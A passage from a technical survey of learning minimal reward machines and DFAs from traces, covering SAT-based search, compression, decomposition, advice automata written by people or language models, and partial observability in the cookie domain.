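A prefix tree often contains many copies of the same subtree. Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), in *DFAMiner*, remove these copies before calling the solver. The result is a three-valued DFA, whose states can accept, reject or give no verdict, and it classifies exactly the strings in the sample. The construction works from the leaves towards the root:

1. Merge all leaves that have the same verdict.
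2. Take the nodes whose children are already done. Merge two of them if they have the same verdict and the same outgoing edges, leading to the same merged nodes.
3. Continue until the root is done.

Compressing the tree with a hash table of finished nodes takes time proportional to the tree's size. If the strings arrive in alphabetical order, DFAMiner can compress each branch once it is complete, so it never has to store the full tree.

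For reward traces, the comparison would use the rewards on the edges instead of verdicts. In X, the four nodes where traces end merge into one, and oc and cc merge into another, which reduces nine nodes to five. These are the same five classes that k-tails produces when k is 2 or more. k-tails uses them as the states of the final machine, whereas DFAMiner passes them to a solver that can combine them further.

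The formula must change slightly, because a merged node may correspond to several states of the machine. Suppose the coffee machine stays in "has coffee" after a delivery. The trace oo then ends in "no coffee yet" and co ends in "has coffee", although both traces end at the same merged node. DFAMiner therefore lets a node have several colours and requires its recorded future to be correct from each of them. This does not exclude any consistent machine, so the minimum stays the same.

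Dell'Erba and colleagues compared DFAMiner with DFA-Inductor, a tool by Ulyantsev and colleagues, on 100 random samples for each DFA size. Each sample had 50 strings per DFA state, over a two-letter alphabet. The time limit was 1,200 seconds, and the averages count unfinished runs as 1,200 seconds.

| States | Nodes in prefix tree | Nodes after compression | DFA-Inductor: seconds (solved) | DFAMiner: seconds (solved) |
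|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,349 | 461 | 50.9 (100%) | 16.8 (100%) |
| 12 | 1,643 | 559 | 399.5 (96%) | 162.4 (100%) |
| 13 | 1,791 | 604 | 850.0 (74%) | 418.6 (97%) |
| 14 | 1,930 | 648 | 1,125.6 (19%) | 861.1 (69%) |
| 15 | 2,063 | 690 | 1,183.0 (6%) | 1,062.0 (34%) |
| 16 | 2,196 | 726 | 1,188.2 (1%) | 1,164.0 (5%) |

DFAMiner was about three times as fast at ten states. Each extra state also roughly tripled its running time, so the speedup allows about one more state in the same time. A later version of DFA-Inductor with a tighter encoding of the state numbering was usually slower than DFAMiner, but it solved a few fourteen-state samples on which DFAMiner ran out of time. DFAMiner's improvement and the tighter encoding affect different parts of the formula and could be combined.

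Times from different papers are hard to compare. Ulyantsev and colleagues reported an average of 560 seconds at sixteen states in their 2016 experiments, also with 50 strings per state and with a one-hour limit. In the newer tests, their tool solved only 1% of such samples within twenty minutes. The two papers used different solvers, computers and random samples.

Compression works far better when the data are regular. Dell'Erba and colleagues also generated samples from parity games, a type of two-player game used in software verification, by applying a fixed rule to all words of a given length. With five letters and words of length ten, the prefix tree has 3,369,694 nodes and the compressed automaton has 747. In the largest case they list, DFAMiner found a nine-state DFA for about 43 billion labeled words, using extra constraints specific to these games. So a huge sample is not an obstacle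 if it compresses well and the machine is small. Logs from an agent that repeats one task may compress better than random strings, but these experiments did not include reward traces.

### Several small automata instead of one

Some tasks need many states only because they combine independent conditions. An automaton that accepts once an agent has collected five items in any order needs 32 states, one for each subset of items. Five two-state automata can do the same job if each tracks one item.

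Meng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, search for such sets of DFAs, which accept a string only if every member accepts it. They could not use DFAMiner's compression unchanged, because it lets rejected strings share a node. Only one DFA has to reject each of these strings, and when two of them share a node, the formula no longer guarantees that some DFA rejects each one. In early experiments, the solver returned sets of DFAs that contradicted the sample. Meng and colleagues therefore give each rejected string its own node. The parity-game sample that DFAMiner reduced to 747 nodes then needs 443,763, which is still only about an eighth of the full tree.

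On samples that took both methods at least five seconds, the new encoding was between 1.4 and 80.3 times as fast as the prefix-tree encoding. With four letters and sets of four DFAs, the prefix-tree encoding solved 85 of 1,090 samples and ran out of memory on 981, while the new one solved all of them. On the easiest samples, the new encoding took over 2 seconds and the prefix-tree encoding about half a second, because the compression took longer than it saved.

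Meng and colleagues also searched for the set with the fewest states in total, and here the number of labels had a clear effect. With a limit of ten minutes per sample, their tool solved every sample with two or four labels, 80% of those with six, 58% with eight and 65% with ten. None of the solved samples needed more than ten states in total.

### Adding traces only when needed

Many traces in a log repeat information that others already contain, so the solver may not need them all. An incremental search works like this:

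1. Give the solver a few traces and find a minimal machine for them.
2. Replay all the other traces on that machine, which is fast.
3. If the machine gets one wrong, add that trace to the formula and solve again.
4. Stop when the machine reproduces the whole sample.

The result is still minimal. Any machine that fits the whole sample also fits the chosen traces, so if no smaller machine fits the chosen traces, none fits the whole sample.

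For X, the search might start with co. A one-state machine fits this trace but gives the wrong rewards on oo. Once oo is added to the formula, the machine needs two states. The solver may then choose the wrong transition for a second coffee, in which case the machine gives the wrong rewards on cco, and that trace is added too. The trace oco never has to be added, because every two-state machine that fits the other three also fits it.

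*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle in a learning loop. Its automaton tracks a hidden pattern of events that changes how the environment behaves. The SAT solver receives only the episodes that contradicted an earlier automaton.

*An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) describes an algorithm that chooses strings more deliberately, asking a teacher about those that should help tell states apart. The teacher may answer "don't care", so a fixed sample can serve as the teacher, with "don't care" as the answer for every string it does not contain. The algorithm keeps a set of nodes that all conflict with one another, which gives a lower bound on the number of states, and uses an SMT solver to find a candidate DFA. Adding clauses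 that forbid merging conflicting nodes made the solver significantly faster. The algorithm solved almost all of a standard benchmark collection within 200 seconds, while an earlier algorithm solved only about half.

On industrial benchmarks, it was up to 100 times as fast as a method that used RPNI, even though its DFAs were guaranteed to be minimal. Laumen and colleagues also describe DAALder, a tool that applies a similar idea to state merging. It leaves a very large log in a database, retrieves only the parts of the prefix tree it needs, and passes the resulting tree to a state-merging program.

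Incremental search can also use ideas from merging. Dell'Erba and colleagues mention a specialised 2019 method by Avellaneda and Petrenko that is inspired by RPNI and has its own rules for choosing which variable the solver sets next. Its implementation depends heavily on one solver, MiniSAT, so it cannot easily benefit from newer ones.

### Merging before solving

Heule and Verwer ran a few steps of EDSM before calling the SAT solver. They observe that adding a search procedure to EDSM almost always improves its results, and that SAT solvers have much more advanced search techniques than the procedures written for this purpose.

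These merges can exclude the smallest machine because they force two nodes into the same state. DFAMiner's compression avoids this by letting a merged node have several colours. Dell'Erba and colleagues raise the same objection to two constructions from 1995 that compress the sample with RPNI-style merges. The compressed automaton may already accept or reject strings outside the sample, so a solver using it is no longer guaranteed to find the smallest machine.

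A machine found after preliminary merges still fits all the traces, so its size is an upper bound on the minimum. Using only some of the traces gives a lower bound. If no six-state machine fits a tenth of the traces, none fits all of them, so the minimum is at least seven. If merging also produces a seven-state machine, that machine is minimal, and the solver does not need to process the full sample.

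For the three-trace sample where RPNI found three states, the upper bound is three, and the lower bound is two because o has two different rewards. One solver run on the original tree determines whether the minimum is two or three.

### How small the published tasks are

The reward-machine tasks in published experiments are mostly within reach of exact search. The ISA tasks needed three to eight states, and even the hardest used only about 117 short traces. The two tasks of Corazza and colleagues are no larger. One depends on visiting four places in order and takes five states and six labels, while the other depends on a pattern of six consecutive actions and takes seven states and two labels. Ulyantsev and colleagues tested their encoding on larger automata, random DFAs with 10 to 20 states.

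It is therefore unclear how exact methods would perform on a reward machine with fifteen or twenty states. Results for DFAs may be too pessimistic, because a reward trace has an output at every step, while many nodes in a DFA learner's tree can lack a verdict. In DFAMiner's ten-state tests, 500 strings produced a tree of about 1,349 nodes, more than 800 of which had no verdict. But most reward outputs are usually 0 and do little to distinguish states. Agents also tend to repeat similar routes, so their traces may miss parts of the machine that random strings would reach.

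### Choosing a method

The sizes in this guide come mostly from experiments with random DFAs over two letters, so they are rough starting points for reward machines.

| Situation | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 states, proof of minimality needed | SAT search with breadth-first numbering | a minimal machine, often within minutes |
| About 11 to 15 states, proof needed | the same, with a compressed tree or traces added as needed | a minimal machine, or bounds if time runs out |
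| Up to about 12 states, all minimal machines needed | incremental SAT solver with blocking clauses | a complete list |
| More than about 20 states, or no proof needed | EDSM, or RPNI with several label orders | a consistent machine that may be too large |
| Many traces but few states | traces added as needed | a minimal machine |
| Log too large for memory | streaming or database-backed merging | an approximate machine to check against the log |
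| Many events at once, up to about 6 states | ISA, with formulas on the edges | fewest states for the chosen limit on edges |
| Several independent conditions, verdicts only | a set of small DFAs | fewest states in total, for small samples |

For a log that fits in memory, EDSM is a sensible first step even if the goal is to prove minimality, because it is fast and gives an upper bound on the number of states. A greedy clique search gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, the machine from EDSM is minimal. Otherwise, the solver can repeatedly look for a machine with one state fewer than the best so far, until no such machine exists. If it runs out of time first, the smallest machine found still fits every trace, and the lower bound limits how much smaller the minimum could be.

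## What the preference for the smallest machine keeps and drops

The smallest machine that fits the traces may be the wrong one, even if a solver has proved that no smaller machine fits. Small changes to the sample X show which parts of a reward rule the preference for few states keeps and which it drops.

### Why few states help

Researchers prefer the smallest automaton because they hope it will generalise well, as *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains. Counting supports this hope, because a machine with few states can fit only a few patterns of rewards.

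The prefix tree for X has eight edges, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign rewards of 0 and 1 to them. One-state machines can reproduce 4 of these patterns and two-state machines 64. Even if coin tosses had set the rewards in X, a two-state machine would fit them one time in four, so fitting these four short traces is weak evidence for the machine. A tree with 30 edges has over a billion patterns, and two-state machines can reproduce at most 256 of them, so a chance fit would be very unlikely. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (2009) cites the general result that the capacity of n-state DFAs to fit arbitrary verdicts grows only in proportion to n log n.

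Xu and colleagues have another reason to require a minimal machine. The true machine fits every sample, so a minimal machine never has more states than the true one, and their learning loop can therefore change its machine only finitely many times. The final machine also gives the right rewards. If it gave a wrong reward on some sequence that the environment can produce, it would also do so on one of limited length. The agent keeps exploring, so it would eventually produce that limited-length sequence and force another change.

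This length is at most 2^(m+1) × (n + 1) − 1 labels for an environment with m states and a true machine with n states. For the office gridworld, which has 108 cells, and a two-state machine, the limit is about 2 × 10³³ labels. This is a worst-case figure, and Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their office experiments.

With a fixed sample, only the limit on the number of states still applies. If the labels are correct and sufficient, the smallest machine can have too few states but never too many. The procedure has no later step that adds the missing states.

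### Rules that no trace breaks

Suppose the log contains only direct, successful deliveries, (co, 01) and (cco, 001). A one-state machine reproduces every reward in this log by outputting 0 for c and 1 for o. It does not require coffee first, so it rewards any office visit. On oo it outputs 11, while the real rewards are 00.

The requirement vanished because no recorded trace breaks it. If every agent in the log fetches coffee first, the rewards are the same whether or not coffee is necessary, and leaving out the requirement saves a state. Adding the single trace (o, 0) would rule out the machine without the requirement, but adding more deliveries of the same kind would not. The trace (oco, 001) would also rule it out, because this successful episode includes an unrewarded office visit without coffee. The log therefore needs steps at which an agent tried to earn the reward without meeting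 the condition, but those steps can come from successful episodes.

Agents that are good at a task rarely take such steps. Parac and colleagues warn that traces from a trained policy cluster around near-optimal paths, so the learner may receive successful examples of only one path. They add the beginnings of successful and failed traces as incomplete examples, which discourages overgeneralisation when each trace is labeled only as a success or failure. Reward traces already contain this information because they record a reward at every step. The beginnings of co and cco also include no office visit without coffee.

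They also generate artificial traces from the machine the agent is currently using. The procedure lists every path through the machine to an accepting or rejecting state, drops steps from each path in all possible ways, and records how the machine classifies what is left. For the coffee task, the path "coffee, office" yields "office" alone as an incomplete trace, which is the missing example. This works only if the current machine already requires coffee, so the procedure can preserve a rule that an earlier machine contained but cannot discover a new one.

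### Choosing the tightest automaton instead

The same problem arises in learning automata from positive examples only. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out that the smallest DFA for such data has one state and accepts everything. Following an earlier proposal by Avellaneda and Petrenko, they limit the DFA to n states and look for one whose language is minimal, meaning that no other DFA within the limit accepts all the examples and only part of the same language. Their algorithm starts with the DFA that accepts everything and repeatedly uses a SAT solver to find a stricter one, until none exists.

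Several DFAs can be minimal in this sense. In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, Bordais and Neider (2025) count the strings of length up to 2n − 2 that each DFA accepts, instead of comparing languages, and choose the DFA with the lowest count. They prove that this DFA is also minimal in the earlier sense. Deciding whether a DFA with a count of at most k exists is NP-complete. Their algorithm was slower than that of Roy and colleagues, but a quick search for a low-count DFA looked promising as a first step for the older method.

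For the two successes co and cco, the result of this rule depends entirely on the limit n:

| States allowed | Strings that the chosen DFA accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | all strings |
| 2 | co, cco and others, including o alone |
| 3 | any number of coffees, even none, then one office visit |
| 4 | at least one coffee, then one office visit |
| 5 | only co and cco |

The four-state DFA includes the coffee requirement but rejects oco, which the real task rewards. The five-state DFA accepts only the examples. The two traces don't determine which row to choose, and no row gives the real rule. Preferring few states makes the automaton too permissive, while preferring a small language can make it too strict. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone, however many there are, cannot identify DFAs in general.

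### Ties and one-time rewards

Both minimal machines for the full sample X keep the coffee requirement, but they differ in what happens after a delivery. The trace (coo, 010) fits only the machine that requires fresh coffee, while (coo, 011) would fit only the one that rewards every later office visit. No shorter sequence distinguishes the two. In general, any two different reward machines with n and m states differ on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 labels, which is three here. The missing trace may therefore be very short, but an agent has to return to the office without coffee to produce it.

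Now suppose that the environment pays for the first delivery only. Both two-state machines are then wrong, but X cannot reveal this, because none of its traces contains a second delivery. Adding (coco, 0100) does. In both machines, c leads to the "has coffee" state from everywhere, and o earns 1 there, so the second delivery would earn 1. The new trace forces a third state, v₂, for "already paid":

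| State | On reading c | On reading o |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | go to v₁, reward 0 | stay in v₀, reward 0 |
| v₁ | stay in v₁, reward 0 | go to v₂, reward 1 |
| v₂ | stay in v₂, reward 0 | stay in v₂, reward 0 |

This is the intended machine, but eleven other three-state machines also fit the five traces, counting machines that differ only in state numbering as one. In one of them, coffee leads from v₂ back to v₀, so the agent earns a second reward if it picks up coffee twice after the first delivery and then delivers again. That machine outputs 01001 on cocco, where the intended one outputs 01000. The fifth trace corrected the number of states but increased the number of minimal machines from two to twelve, because it does little to constrain the new state's transitions. Adding (coo, 010) to the sample still leaves six machines.

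Representing a limit on the number of rewards takes many states. If the environment rewards only the first m deliveries, the machine needs 2m + 1 states, two for each rewarded delivery and one for afterwards. Unless some trace goes beyond the limit, the smallest machine that fits the traces has two states and no limit.

### Sequences the environment cannot produce

More traces would settle all the cases so far, but some gaps remain no matter how many traces one collects. Xu and colleagues call a label sequence attainable if the environment can produce it with probability above zero. Traces contain only attainable sequences, so no sample constrains a machine's rewards on unattainable ones.

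In their driving task, the designers' machine has separate states for driving on a priority road, driving on an ordinary road, having stopped, and having broken the rules. In one run, RPNI inferred a different machine that agreed with the designers' on every attainable sequence. Any method that only has to match the traces, including an exact search for a minimal machine, can also return a machine that differs from the designers'.

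The difference is harmless when an agent trains on the same map, because every reward it can earn there is correct, but it matters if the environment changes. Suppose the task is to bring coffee to the office, and the only route there leads past the coffee machine, so the agent always has fresh coffee when it arrives. A one-state reward machine that rewards any office visit is then correct on all attainable sequences, and it would still be the smallest after a million traces. If the office gets a second door that bypasses the coffee machine, the same reward machine will wrongly reward agents that arrive without coffee.

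It also matters to a person who reads the machine to learn the rule. In the one-state machine, coffee appears irrelevant. The designers may have intended coffee as a requirement, but the rewards in that building are the same whether or not it is required.

In *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) describe a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger at location A and drop the passenger off at B. The label f means that the passenger is standing at B, which happens only if the taxi has succeeded. The smallest machine therefore rewards f and leaves out the pick-up. No trace contradicted this machine, so the learning loop never revised it. It predicted every reward correctly but did not help the taxi learn, because the taxi could not observe everything it needed to know and the machine did not keep track of the rest.

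### Adding what a person knows

Neider and colleagues address this by letting a person supply part of the rule as a DFA, which they call advice. A label sequence may earn a positive reward at its last step only if the advice DFA accepts it. The person does not have to know the size of any reward or the complete task.

The solver then looks for the smallest machine that fits the traces and respects the advice. To check the advice, the formula runs both automata side by side:

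1. A Boolean variable for each pair of states, one from the reward machine and one from the advice DFA, is true if some label sequence leads to both states at once.
2. The pair of initial states is true.
3. If a pair is true, then for every label, the pair of states that this label leads to is also true.
4. If a label takes the advice DFA from a true pair into a rejecting state, the reward machine must not output a positive reward on that label.

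In the sample with only co and cco, the advice "no reward before the first coffee" rules out the one-state machine, because that machine gives a reward for o on its own. The smallest machines now have two states, and they are the same two machines that fit X. The advice replaces both traces that contain an office visit without coffee, but it still does not determine what happens after a delivery.

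Advice also covers sequences that the environment cannot produce, since the formula applies to every label sequence. In the taxi task, the advice was that label a, which marks location A without its passenger, must come before any reward. The solver then had to add a state for the pick-up, although no data could have shown that it was needed. The taxi reached the optimal reward only with this advice or with a DFA that described the whole task.

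Good advice also greatly reduces computation. Neider and colleagues tested this on an office task in which the agent visits b, d, b and g in that order. The table gives medians over 30 runs, except for the number of inferences, which is an average.

| Advice | Training steps | Inference time in seconds | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 454,500 | 149.0 | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| b, then d | 189,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
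| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Not all true advice had this effect. Naming only the final location, g, reduced the number of training steps but increased the inference time.

Their algorithm discards advice as soon as a rewarded trace contradicts it, and in their experiments it recovered quickly from wrong advice. A fixed sample offers less protection. Suppose someone wrongly advises that rewards stop at the third coffee. No trace in X contains three coffees, so nothing contradicts the advice, and the smallest machine grows from two states to four to respect it. The solver would correctly prove that machine minimal, but two of its states would come from the person's mistake. Shehab and colleagues also reserve a constraint for prior knowledge in their SAT formula, where wrong knowledge could add states in the same way.

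### Letting a language model write the advice

Writing a DFA takes some expertise. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which current models have long surpassed, to write one. They prompted it to answer as an expert on American traffic rules and describe a right turn step by step. With further prompts, they had it turn the steps into events and actions, and then into states and transitions.

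The resulting DFA serves as advice. If the agent earns a reward on a sequence that the DFA rejects, the algorithm adds this sequence to the prompt and asks for a new DFA. It can make only a fixed number of requests, after which learning can continue without advice. Because language models make mistakes, the convergence proof allows for a model that always gives the worst possible answer. Even such a model can produce only a limited number of wrong DFAs, and the agent eventually finds a trace that shows each one is wrong.

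In two driving tasks, the method reached an optimal policy about 30% faster than learning without advice. In the second task, the true machine rewarded the car for reaching its destination by any route, but the model's DFA mistakenly required it to pass through a particular intersection first. The model removed this requirement after the car earned a reward by another route.

If the log had been fixed and every car in it had driven through that intersection, the requirement would have stayed. The smallest machine leaves out rules that nobody broke, whereas a language model may add rules that only describe usual practice. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the rest would be just as hard to detect from the traces. The convergence proof does not cover a fixed log, because it assumes that the agent keeps exploring.

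### Preferring several small automata

Counting the states of a single automaton also penalizes tasks that combine independent conditions, which a set of small DFAs can describe more simply. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to observe two pairs of symbols, each pair in the right order. A single DFA for this task needs nine states, while a set with one small DFA for each pair is much easier to read.

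With several DFAs, "smallest" can mean different things. A pair with three states each and a pair with two and four states may both fit the examples, and neither pair is smaller in every respect. Lauffer and colleagues therefore return every combination of sizes that no other solution improves on. They try the combinations in increasing order and call a SAT solver for each. This takes longer than finding one DFA, but with ten examples over two symbols and a ten-minute limit, it could handle tasks made up of up to eleven DFAs.

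They also used the method to infer a task from demonstrations in a gridworld. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding one type of tile, and if it touched a second type, it had to visit a third before the goal. The set of DFAs matched this task exactly, but a single DFA from earlier work allowed a sequence of visits that the task forbids. This is only one task, and the two results may come from different examples, because the program that interpreted the demonstrations generated its own labeled examples as it ran.

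Learning a set of DFAs does not recover a rule that no trace breaks. For the successful traces co and cco, two one-state DFAs that accept everything are consistent and as small as possible. The method favours rules that split into separate conditions, but it can recover a condition only if some trace in the data breaks it.

Parac and colleagues measure size by the total length of the automaton's rules. They add a penalty for each example the automaton gets wrong and choose the automaton with the lowest total. This favours short formulas over few states. It can also drop a rule that a trace shows, if the penalty for ignoring the trace is smaller than the length the rule would add.

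### Is every preference just a bias?

A defender of the smallest machine can reply that these alternatives have biases too. Infinitely many machines fit any finite sample, so choosing one requires a preference that doesn't come from the data. For example, the sample of two successes can lead to a machine that ignores coffee, one that requires it, or one that accepts only the recorded sequences, depending on the preference.

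But the reply gives no reason to prefer few states. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study a learner that receives the correct verdict for every string up to some length and returns the simplest hypothesis that fits. They prove that no other learner can guarantee success on every target up to a given complexity with shorter strings. For DFAs with at most c states, strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough.

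However, the theorem holds for any measure of complexity. A learner that prefers few states is optimal if we measure the target's difficulty in states, and a learner that prefers short formulas is optimal if we measure it by formula length. Chen and colleagues therefore give a good argument for minimising some measure of complexity, but not for choosing the number of states as that measure.

The argument for minimizing states depends on the assumption that real reward rules need few of them. This is true of the published benchmark tasks, but researchers designed those tasks. Some rules are easy to describe but need many states. For example, "Reward the first ten deliveries" needs 21. A preference for few states will simplify such rules unless the traces contain evidence for every distinction.

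The preference for the smallest machine also tends to err by dropping conditions that every agent in the log respected, and these may include the most important prohibitions. For example, if no agent ever stepped on a decoration, the traces contain no evidence that doing so ends the episode.

This makes little difference when predicting the rewards of similar agents, but it can make a large difference when training a new agent, because the agent will learn the easiest way to earn the machine's reward. With the one-state coffee machine, the easiest way is to walk straight to the office, which earns no reward in the real environment.

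## When the agent cannot see the whole state

In the office gridworld, the agent always sees which cell it is in, so it only has to remember whether it has picked up coffee. Many agents work under partial observability, where an observation does not determine the environment's state. These agents need memory to predict both their next observation and their reward. The smallest consistent machine stores only the information needed to predict rewards, which in some environments is none.

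### The cookie domain

Toro Icarte and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid with an orange, a green and a blue room connected by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cookie and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before reaching the cookie, the old cookie disappears and a new one appears at random. The agent sees only the room it is in.

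The labels record the colour of the current room, whether a cookie is in sight, whether the agent has just pressed the button and whether it has just eaten a cookie. The reward depends only on the last of these, so a one-state machine that outputs 1 when the agent has just eaten a cookie, and 0 otherwise, reproduces every possible trace. RPNI and a SAT solver would both return this machine, and no further traces could contradict it.

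The one-state machine does not help an agent in the hallway, though. Suppose the agent has pressed the button, found the green room empty and stepped back out. The cookie must be in the blue room. If the agent had found the blue room empty instead, the cookie would be in the green room. The hallway looks the same in both cases, and the machine is in the same state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare this machine with two larger ones:

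| Machine | States | Meaning of the states |
|---|---|---|
| naive | 1 | none |
| "optimal" | 3 | no cookie; check the blue room; go to the green room |
| perfect | 4 | no cookie; cookie in either room; cookie in green; cookie in blue |

All three machines output the same rewards, so the additional states serve only as memory for the agent. The naive machine is still the best of the three for someone who only wants to know what earns reward.

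Three states are enough for the best possible policy because the agent can always check the blue room first. But finding such a machine would require working out the best policy for every candidate, which Toro Icarte and colleagues thought would take too much computation. They instead looked for the four-state machine, which tracks the cookie whichever room the agent checks first.

### Perfect reward machines

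A reward machine is perfect if its current state and the current observation predict the future as well as the whole history does. Let oₜ, aₜ and rₜ be the observation, action and reward at step t, and uₜ the machine's state. For every history that any policy can produce, a perfect machine must satisfy

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ).

The naive machine fails this test in the hallway. If the agent has found the green room empty, it is certain to see a cookie when it enters the blue room, but the observation "hallway" and the machine's only state are not enough to predict this.

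Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the best policy based on the observation and the state of a perfect machine is also the best policy overall. They also show that if only finitely many belief states can arise, a machine with one state for each of them is perfect. A belief state is the probability the agent should assign to each possible state of the environment, given what it has seen and done. In the cookie domain, the beliefs about the cookie are "none", "fifty-fifty", "green" and "blue", which gives the four states in the table.

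The proof uses a separate event for each action-observation pair. A perfect machine may not exist with a smaller set of events, for example if the labels do not show whether a room contains a cookie.

### The LRM objective

Testing the definition directly would require a model that predicts observations, which may be images. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore predict only the next label, and only whether it is possible. For each machine state u and label ℓ, let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that ever come next in the traces when the machine is in state u and the current label is ℓ. Their optimisation problem, called LRM, is to choose the transitions that minimise

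Σᵢ Σₜ log |N(uᵢₜ, ℓᵢₜ)|,

where i runs over the traces and t over the steps that have a successor. The user sets a maximum number of states. A step costs nothing if only one label can follow, and more if many can. The sum is smallest when the machine's memory rules out as many next labels as possible.

For a small example, let r be the orange room, p pressing the button and h the hallway. Let g and b be the green and blue rooms when empty, and G and B the same rooms with a cookie. Four episodes start in the orange room and stop when the agent sees the cookie: rphG, rphB, rphghB and rphbhG. Only h can be followed by more than one symbol.

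| Machine | What can follow the hallway | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| naive | g, b, G or B, on all six occasions | 6 log 4 ≈ 8.3 |
| "optimal" | only G after an empty blue room; any of the four on the other five occasions | 5 log 4 ≈ 6.9 |
| perfect | only B after an empty green room, and only G after an empty blue room; any of the four on the other four occasions | 4 log 4 ≈ 5.5 |

No machine can do better on these traces. All four begin with rph, so any deterministic machine is in the same state after rph in each trace, and any of the four labels can follow.

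In general, a perfect machine within the limit on states achieves the lowest possible objective value as the data grow, provided that the agent sometimes tries every action in every situation. The limit matters most when data are scarce, because a larger machine can then achieve a lower value by memorising the traces. With 1,000 steps of experience in the cookie domain, the lowest average value was 12.6 for machines with at most five states and 6.5 for those with at most ten, although the perfect machine needs only four. With a million steps, the lowest values were almost identical, at 26,462.6 and 26,461.7.

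### What the objective leaves out

The LRM objective does not include rewards. Once the search has fixed the transitions, each entry in the machine's table gets its average reward in the traces. The resulting machine may therefore not be consistent.

The coffee sample X shows how this can go wrong. If each trace starts with an empty label for the starting cell, then coffee and office can each follow any of the labels empty, coffee and office, in both the two-state coffee machine and a one-state machine. Both machines therefore have an objective value of 10 log 2, or about 6.9. The objective does not favor the machine that tracks whether the agent has coffee, because carrying coffee changes the agent's reward but not where it can go next. The one-state machine would assign every office visit a reward of 0.5, the average over three rewarded visits and three unrewarded ones.

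One can reduce this risk by making the reward itself an event, such as "has just eaten a cookie" in the cookie domain. The machine then has to predict when that event is possible.

The objective is also insensitive to changes in probability. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a grid in which an invisible force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up towards a cookie. A button turns the force on or off. A perfect machine needs two states, one for each setting. But the agent can still reach the cookie with the force on, though less often, so remembering the setting rules out no labels and does not improve the objective.

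### How the solvers compared

In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues tried integer programming and evolutionary algorithms, among other methods, and settled on tabu search, which starts with a random machine and repeatedly moves to the best machine that differs from the current one in one transition. It keeps a list of recent machines and does not return to them, which helps it escape local optima.

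Their 2021 study compared four solvers on 120 problems from three domains. The solvers were integer programming, constraint programming, tabu search, and a simpler local search that restarts from a new random machine whenever it gets stuck. Only the first two can in principle prove that a solution is the best possible. Each solver had ten minutes per problem on 62 processor cores. The table shows how often each solver found the best machine among the 30 problems of each size. Ties count for every solver involved.

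| Steps of experience | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search with restarts | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |

The exact solvers did better on small samples, where memorising is the main risk, but worse on the large samples that the objective requires. Tabu search usually came close to local search, with an average objective value of 7,325 against 7,252 (lower is better). These results are for commercial solvers from around 2020, so newer versions may handle larger samples.

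*Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares the machines found by tabu search with handcrafted perfect ones. Most have an objective value no higher than the handcrafted machine's on the same traces. A lower value can be a sign of error, because the machine may treat a possible label as impossible in a given situation when the traces don't include it there. With a fixed sample, there are no later traces to correct this error.

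### What the agents achieved

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LRM in a learning loop. The agent first acted at random for 200,000 steps, then inferred a machine. Whenever the agent observed a label that the machine did not allow, it searched for a better machine and, if it found one, relearned its policy from scratch.

They also used two domains with the same floor plan as the cookie domain. In the symbol domain, a sign in the orange room shows the agent which symbol to visit and sometimes in which room. In the 2-keys domain, the agent must open two doors to reach coffee, but it can carry only one key at a time and does not know where the keys are. The perfect machine they drew for this task has seven states.

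Agents with LRM reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and a nearly optimal one in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, an agent with a separate neural network for each machine state did considerably better than one with a single network. Four deep reinforcement-learning algorithms from 2016 and 2017 made little progress in any domain. Three used recurrent networks as memory, and the fourth took the last ten observations as input. The comparison favoured these algorithms, because the graphs show their best results but only the median for LRM.

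Agents with recurrent memory have continued to do worse than reward-machine agents on tasks of this kind. In 2026, Parac and colleagues found that their reward-machine agent, even with noisy labels, outperformed a recurrent version of PPO, one of the same four algorithms.

### Separate machines for rewards and observations

Wu and colleagues also prefer small machines, but they infer two of them. A reward machine predicts rewards, and a transition machine predicts the next observation. Each machine only has to be large enough to make its own predictions.

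Their example has a corridor, a room with a key, a locked room with a toilet and a room with a sofa. The agent sees only which of these areas it is in. It must fetch the key, visit the toilet and then sit on the sofa, which earns a reward of 1. Sitting down too early ends the episode without a reward. Two actions show what the agent has to remember:

| Events so far | Going up from the corridor leads to | Sitting on the sofa earns |
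|---|---|---|
| none | the corridor | 0 |
| key | the locked room | 0 |
| key, toilet | the locked room | 1 |

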